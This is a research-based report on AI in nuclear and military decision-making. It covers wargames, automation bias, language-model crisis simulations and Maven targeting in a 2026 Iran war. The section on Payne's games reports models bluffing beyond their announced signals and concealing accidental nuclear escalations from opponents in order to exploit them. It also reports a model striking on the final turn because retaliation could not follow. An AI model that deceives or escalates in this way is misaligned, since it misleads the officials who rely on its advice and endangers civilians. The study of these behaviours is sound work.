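Remote control does not guarantee good judgement either. Breaking Defense, describing a later exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea, notes that remote operators perceive much less of what is happening, even when the communications link works. The person formally in charge of a drone can therefore have a poor idea of what it has just encountered.

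RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. Today's AI models are much better at interpreting human behaviour than those of 2020. Speed would still be a problem, because a weapon that fires back within a second leaves an opponent no time to send a signal.

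According to RAND, crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest this is because an attacker who kills a crew should expect a much harsher response than one who destroys a drone. A government that replaces its crewed ships and aircraft with drones may therefore face more attacks, each less likely to start a war.

RAND called its work exploratory, and the findings about speed need particular caution. Its summary does not give the number of players. It also describes no comparison game with slower machines, so the scenario itself may have caused some of the escalation. The autonomous weapons were imaginary, so someone had to decide how they would behave, and different assumptions could have led to less escalation.

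People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Chivvis and Kavanagh report that in one experiment from Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), participants were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. So although countries tend to stay calm when they lose their own machines, they may be less forgiving than usual when an enemy's machine kills their people.

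One reason may be that people assume a machine does what its owners designed it to do. In their Taiwan workshop, Chivvis and Kavanagh told the experts that China had taken humans out of part of its decision-making. The experts found it very hard to interpret China's intentions, because they could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen each move. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect real officials to tend to read aggressive behaviour as deliberate, even if it came from a malfunction. After an autonomous weapon fires, officials may know exactly what happened and still need time to find out whether anyone meant it, whereas officers facing a nuclear false alarm ask whether an attack has happened at all.

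### A way into the enemy's missiles

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studies how cyberweapons affect the temptation to use nuclear ones. Its wargame was by far the largest of these, with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half were senior professionals, and 71% were American. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took control of it. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

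The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about nuclear command and control. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to theirs. The rest faced both conditions or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
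|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour, own system safe | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour and be hacked | 38% | 11% |
| Could only be hacked | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% in the second crisis was roughly six teams and the 11% roughly three, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why teams with an exploit made about nine nuclear attacks while a similar number of teams without one made none.

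The vulnerable teams in this game held back, whereas in the payoff example in the section on deterrence theory, vulnerable countries were quicker to strike. Among players whose country could be hacked but could not hack the other side, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought the weakness had encouraged nuclear restraint. In the payoff example, a country could still launch its weapons if it acted in time. These players doubted that theirs would work at all, which made a first strike look useless as well as dangerous. The game is therefore a poor test of what happens when a country's missiles work but might not survive an attack.

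Teams with an exploit tended to trust it too much. The instructions described their own cyberattack and the neighbour's in almost the same uncertain terms, but players had more faith in their own. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis. Of the 43 teams that explicitly planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in that crisis, 39 included the cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other military action, such as air strikes.

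The exploit also put its owners under time pressure, because nobody could say how long the access would last. A government that can disable an enemy's missiles today, but perhaps not next week, has a reason to act before diplomacy has run its course. Better warning sensors would not relieve this pressure, because it comes from an opportunity rather than a threat.

Schneider and colleagues report that many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating nuclear launches or by letting lower-level commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour. Under that order, commanders who mistook a serious computer fault for sabotage could start a nuclear war. The researchers quote several such plans but give no percentage, so the game shows that these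 plans appeal to people in a crisis, but not how often they would choose them.

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if it had no effect, a weaker one would not either. It did have an effect, so the results describe a worst case. Players also picked their actions from a fixed list of sixteen, and the earlier experiments on nuclear options showed how much a list can influence a choice. One large study has not settled the subject, and Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, still describes researchers' beliefs about it as full of contradictory assumptions.

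### Letting a computer carry out the threat

Some of the teams that automated their weapons hoped the neighbour would find out and be deterred. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when it is automated. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

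The researchers ran the experiment three times in Britain, twice with members of the public and once with members of parliament. The table shows the effect of automation compared with the ordinary threat.

| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% either way) |
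| Support for using force despite the threat | Down | Slightly down, possibly by chance | Down 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first survey, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 11% to 20% when the threat was automatic. Even so, 42% to 47% supported using force in each version. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

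Automation raised the public's fear of a deliberate launch and of an accidental one by about the same amount. Both fears come from the leader's inability to stop the machine, which makes the leader's threats more believable but also leaves no way to stop a launch caused by a failed sensor.

This trade-off may weaken the threat itself. As an invented example, suppose that before automation, NATO leaders see a 40% chance of nuclear use if they defend Estonia and a 20% chance of an accidental launch if they stay out. Staying out lowers the risk by 20 points. Adding the increases from the first survey, rounded to 12 and 13 points, raises the risks to 52% and 33%, so staying out now lowers the risk by only 19 points. Whatever the starting figures, equal increases leave the benefit of staying out unchanged.

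Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself lead a country to give way. That makes sense if Russia switches the system off in response. If Russia leaves it on to guard its conquest, NATO has given up Estonia and still faces the risk of an accident.

The surveys measured what people believe about accidents, and the real risk could be higher or lower. But the imagined system has an especially dangerous trigger. It would react to the deployment of strike aircraft, rather than to nuclear explosions as Perimeter would, and a deployment would be easy to confuse with a patrol or an exercise.

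Automation made MPs less willing to fight without making the threat more believable, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to something unprecedented. The design may also have contributed, because each MP read both versions of the threat, in random order, while members of the public read only one, and comparing two options can change how people judge them.

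Participants in the automated version of the experiments were all told that intelligence had confirmed the system was real. Outside a survey, nobody can simply give an opponent that assurance. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their article that a government would not show its enemy the computer code, because the code might reveal a weakness, and that it would have good reason to bluff. They think even a reasonable possibility of automation might make opponents hesitate, but the experiments did not test the effect of that uncertainty.

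They also expect most leaders to avoid such systems because of the dangers. The exceptions would be governments that fear an enemy will kill their leaders or that are losing a conventional war. Such governments are already short of time, and automation would remove their remaining chance to catch a mistake.

### Trusting the machine too little, then too much

Most officials are likely to encounter AI as an adviser. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who accepts a machine's advice too readily. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. To test how much advice would influence their answers, the researchers asked participants to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI system, described as either more or less thoroughly trained and tested.

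People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. How much people relied on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

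The participants were ordinary adults, and the Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because junior personnel, rather than national leaders, usually identify aircraft. But real operators train for the job, and their mistakes can kill people, as those of Patriot crews did in 2003. The study was also not designed to test deadlines, although Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment closer to a nuclear crisis, in which survey participants were put in a position like Petrov's with an AI system advising them. It also reports evidence of automation bias, though a student project is weak support.

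AI advice should speed up decisions if people accept it too easily. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that it could also slow a crisis team down, because officials would stop to check it, as the experts in their workshop did.

Whether the delay does harm depends on how the team uses the time. The United States could lose the initiative to its opponent. Or the team could use the assistant to challenge its assumptions and propose options that nobody had raised. Chivvis and Kavanagh think this could reduce people's tendency to fixate on the first option they see, a tendency that also appeared in the surveys on nuclear strikes.

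A team in awe of the system might instead settle on its view without much argument. One expert compared having an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Few people would want to contradict it, especially with little time left. The choice of system could also favour one department over another. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable assistants, so the Defense Department might gain influence over the advice as well as the forces.

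The workshop and the survey may reflect different stages of getting used to AI. The experts closely questioned an unfamiliar, hypothetical assistant. Officials who have used a real one for several months and found it right nearly every time may stop asking how it reached its answers. If so, the delay would shrink as AI became routine, partly because people checked its work less.

Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend giving officials hands-on experience with AI, including where it fails, before a crisis. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about how trust changes with knowledge, the amount of training matters, because a short introductory course could lead officials who were slightly too suspicious of AI to trust it too much.

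## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

How far officials should trust an AI adviser depends on what it tends to advise. Researchers have studied this by having language models play the leaders of imaginary countries or recommend a course of action in an invented crisis. These tests are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat them far more often than they could bring generals together for an exercise. The results describe how the tested models behave in these scenarios.

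In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each playing all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training, in which human raters reward preferred answers. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and reports that changes to the scenario affected the responses significantly. Far more capable models have since replaced all of those in the two studies.

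### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had many more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

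Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The program then revealed both actions and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game outright.

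Separating what a model announced from what it did made it possible to measure bluffing. At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. When its actions reached the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of them went further than it had announced.

The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from an "escalation ladder" by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only descriptions. The scores below were for the analysis. (Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against military targets on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland and cities.)

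| Score | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Major conventional operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
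| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparing a strategic strike as a last warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attacking the capital and population centres |

The spacing of the scores is arbitrary, so 900 does not mean twice as much danger as 450. The order is also odd, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats but rank above actual nuclear strikes.

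### With and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, which the models knew about, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
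|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its highest score in a typical game (the median) rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, a score of 450, in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one.

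Claude's play hardly changed under a deadline. Its median peak was about 850 with or without one, and its win rate fell mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. In one of the losses, a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. It had interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakness and forecast nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

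GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows why the last turns were so dangerous. In a contest over mineral deposits, the model was behind on turn 15, the final turn. Its reasoning included the words "there is no future turn to recover", and it launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

This differs from the haste in the experiments on people, in which participants had only seconds to think. GPT-5.2 was running out of moves, but it went through the same three stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. Its position was closer to that of the wargame teams who could hack an enemy's missiles but did not know how long their access would last.

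The game also made a late strike unusually attractive. Because play stopped at the deadline, a nuclear attack on the final turn could win the game without risking retaliation. A real government that fired a nuclear weapon just before a deadline would still face the consequences afterward.

Because the deadlines were part of the scenarios, the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenarios' other features, as Payne acknowledges. The games without deadlines concerned a test of an alliance or a contest between a rising and a declining power. Some of the games with deadlines were much more frightening. In one, the instructions to each model stated that its opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and the instructions said all options had to be considered.

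Two details suggest that the deadline did matter. The text of the minerals scenario did not mention nuclear weapons or national survival, yet GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of those games and 725 in the other. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 played the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline and de-escalated, even though it was told that survival depended on striking first. Leaving out its game against itself, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of four games without a deadline and eight of eight with one. The sample is small, but if the type of game made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

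*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested different time cues separately in ordinary negotiations. One group of AI negotiators learned the total time only at the start, another saw a countdown at every turn, and a third got repeated reminders to act with urgency but no countdown. The group that got the reminders closed the most deals, and the group that learned the time only at the start closed the fewest. Urgent language can therefore change a model's behaviour without telling it how much time is left. The first-strike scenario was full of such language, so the wording may explain some of the deadline's apparent effect.

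### Accidents that only made things worse

Real crises include mistakes, so Payne added random accidents. Any action scoring 125 or more had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen lower escalation levels, 950 and 725, but the accident rule raised both to 1000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

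A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate and that each model's totals include them. The objection is fair and affects the best-known result. GPT-5.2's highest scores in its eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000 and 1000, for a median of 900. Replacing the two accidental scores of 1000 with the options GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the median to about 790, assuming it had not scored higher earlier in those games. That is still far above 175, so accidents do not explain the change.

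The models' handling of accidents is more worrying than the accidents themselves. When an accident escalated a model's action, the program privately told the model and prompted it to consider telling the other side, but no model did. Opponents took the escalation as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the fear it had caused. The rules gave models a reason to stay silent, since an accident could win territory. A real government that had fired a nuclear weapon by mistake would have a far stronger reason to say so quickly.

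### What the 95% figure counts

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and a signal could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. News reports said that the models had launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, which the results do not establish. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, for example, reported a tactical detonation in 20 of 21 matches.

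The confusion began with the study, which also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. That count covers every action scoring 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950 and actions that accidents had pushed up the scale. A model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in at most 20 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the signalling figure in its headline and quotes the tactical-use figure further down.

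The same problem affects the finding that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every deadline game. In about half of those games, the highest option it chose was a threat, so its peak score alone does not show whether it fired any weapons.

Nuclear strikes were also much rarer turn by turn than the headlines suggest. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model took actions scoring 450 or more at most 11% of the time. Still, in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short article about the study, Payne observes that the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step up the escalation ladder. Opponents also seldom backed down after a strike. They de-escalated on the next turn after only four of 28 actions scoring 450 or more.

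### The same question asked five times

Games played over many turns show how a model behaves against a rival, but advice to a leader is more likely to begin with a single question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

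About half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate. A model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

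GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended a nuclear strike in the other study, so how restrained a model appears can depend on the test.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

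| Model | Prompts on which all five answers matched | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Variation between a model's answers matters to a crisis team with time for only one question. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a certain prompt. Officials who ask once have an 80% chance of not seeing that advice, and a 20% chance of seeing it without learning that the model usually gives different advice. If they ask five times, they have about a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Asking again takes seconds, but officials need more time than that to decide what to do with conflicting answers.

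A model can give consistent answers without being cautious. Gemini's answers were the most consistent in the group, and it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether alarming language changes the advice by adding a sentence saying the situation threatened the country's survival, followed by one that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers clearly changed, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together, so the test cannot separate the effect of the threat to survival from the effect of suggesting a nuclear strike.

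Which country the model was advising made a bigger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and in a sample that the researchers examined closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if officials asked a model to play the opposing side, it would portray North Korea as more threatening than another country, whether or not that was accurate. This would raise the prior in the Bayes calculation before any warning arrived.

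The language of the question may also matter. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high. Multiple choice is also a poor imitation of advice. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics, they tended to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve. A model that can answer freely may be more useful than these scores suggest, but it would also be harder to test.

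### Changing how a model is set up

Users can change some of this behaviour without retraining the model. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight countries. They scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack and ran the game ten times with each change.

The researchers first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. They then added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

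| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Lower temperature probably helped because a nuclear attack scores so highly that even one unlikely decision to launch one can raise the average. The unmodified model launched about six nuclear attacks across its ten games, but none when it was instructed to think about de-escalation.

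Instructing the model to write down how it might reduce the danger had the most effect, while telling it about research on escalation had very little. A staff officer could add the writing instruction in advance, without reducing the time available in a crisis.

Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested a single small model, chosen partly because it had little safety training, and larger models might respond differently. More importantly, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always gave way would score very well, but its advice could endanger a country under attack. An official who wanted aggressive options could also use the settings to get them just as easily.

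Lowering the temperature could also leave officials with fewer contradictory answers from a model that is no better at judging the crisis. Jensen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably have produced more agreement between runs.

### The model or the game

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, *War on the Rocks*, 2026) attributes the escalation to the texts that models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but they express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training texts.

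They also object to calling exercises without human players "wargames". In their view, a wargame exists to study human judgement, and a contest between models produces evidence about models. The objection holds for real crises between human leaders, but it is weaker when the question is how an AI adviser would behave, because then the model is what researchers need to study.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the rules of the games lead AI players to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. Finally,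 the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

Each version was run only a few times. The players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

The benchmark's models almost never recommended nuclear use, although they had presumably learned from much the same literature and chose from a list that included it. This is some evidence that neither the training texts nor a list of options is enough to make models recommend nuclear strikes. The 2024 game gave each country objectives, and Payne's rewarded territory, which fits the idea that assigned goals drive escalation.

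But goals cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played under the same rules and behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 also held back when there was no deadline, even though it had just as much territory to win. Payne suspects, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it, that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance without removing it entirely. Even in its most violent turns, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets.

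The rules seem to set the reward for escalation, and the model's training affects how readily it pursues that reward. Payne's rules favoured the aggressive side. Territory moved towards whoever escalated further, civilian deaths did not affect the score, and concessions earned nothing. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a list. Adding a deadline to some of the games would also answer the question Payne's design left open.

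### What this means for advice to leaders

If goals do drive escalation, the way an official words a question can raise the risk. A president's staff would be more likely to ask a model how to get an invading army out of an ally's territory by Friday than to ask what a sensible country should do. Real requests for military options often include both a goal and a deadline, the conditions that produced the most aggressive play in these games.

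An agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have approved it as a cautious adviser and missed its change of behaviour. Gemini and Claude made a similar mistake as its opponents. Shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated, they predicted that it would show restraint because it had done so earlier. Tests of an adviser should therefore include deadlines, losing positions and urgent language, and vary each separately.

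A real crisis may also differ from anything in the tests. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of reasoning about the situation. An adviser that does this could mislead officials most when events depart from the past, which is also when they would have the least time to notice.

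None of these studies had a human leader receive the advice and decide what to do with it. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five might have no effect on an experienced cabinet, or it might put the idea on the list of options. The surveys on nuclear strikes suggest that being on the list could matter a great deal. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together.

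The percentages are already out of date because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models that played Payne's games, and the newer versions may be calmer or more aggressive. Armed forces also add their own instructions, documents and software, any of which could change a model's advice. The 2026 results are therefore a poor guide to which company's model is safest. Payne published the program for the games, and Jensen and colleagues released their scenarios and prompts, so an agency could run both tests on the exact system it plans to use and repeat them after every update.

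## AI in recent wars and military confrontations

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used a language model in combat on a large scale for the first time, according to The Decoder. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the model, Anthropic's Claude, after a dispute with the company. But *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) explains that the Pentagon needed months to remove it from its systems.

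### What Maven did

Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders find targets and plan strikes. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage. According to Airwars, an American official said publicly for the first time in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for particular strikes, on more than 85 sites and forces in Iraq and Syria. Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

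In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes how commanders used Maven. The account relies largely on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. In Maven, they could pick a target on a screen, see which unit was best placed to hit it, and get a proposed line of attack and choice of weapon. After a strike, the software could go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

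Accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) credits it with ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps operators work with Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Defense One's argument is more specific, since the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. Some reporters may have used "Claude" to mean the whole system. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Olson quotes, listed "simulating battle scenarios" among Claude's uses, which is close to what the crisis simulations tested.

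The target count for the first day comes from news reports, and the count for the first four days comes from Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), gave the next count in a video on 11 March, which DefenseScoop reported. Klare cites a White House count for the first 38 days. The daily averages are calculated from these totals.

| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day since the previous row |
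|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| First 4 days | nearly 2,000 | about 330 |
| To 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 440 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 290 |

The first day was by far the busiest, and it was also the day planners had been able to prepare for. The totals do not show how many targets the software proposed, or how many the American military would have struck without it. The White House described all 13,000 as legitimate military targets, but *The New York Times* and other news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

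### How much time it saved

Defense One, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes the usual steps in choosing targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. Specialists match targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write orders for the units.

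Cooper said that AI could reduce work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, but he did not say which work. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that preparing a list of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran staff did much of it in several minutes. Neither claim comes with a published measurement, but the officials' claim is easier to believe because it concerns a single task that suits software.

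Speeding up one step shortens the whole process by less than the claim suggests. If drawing up a target list takes four hours and the later steps take eight, cutting the first step to five minutes shortens the total by about a third, from twelve hours to just over eight. Drawing up the list faster also gives the people who do the later steps more targets sooner. Ten reviewers working round the clock would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day, but less than five if the list grew to 3,000.

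Humans kept the formal authority to strike. Pentagon policy requires them to select every target, and Cooper said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These statements establish who gave approval, but not how long anyone spent on a target or what they looked at. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality if reviewers simply rely on the machine.

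### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school had once been part of a compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed it as a military site. A second Bloomberg report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), traces how the outdated listing came about. Satellite images confirm the physical changes to the site.

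| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building inside the military compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool that has no link to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
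| February 2026 | Staff enter the site in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it becomes a recommended target for the first day |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

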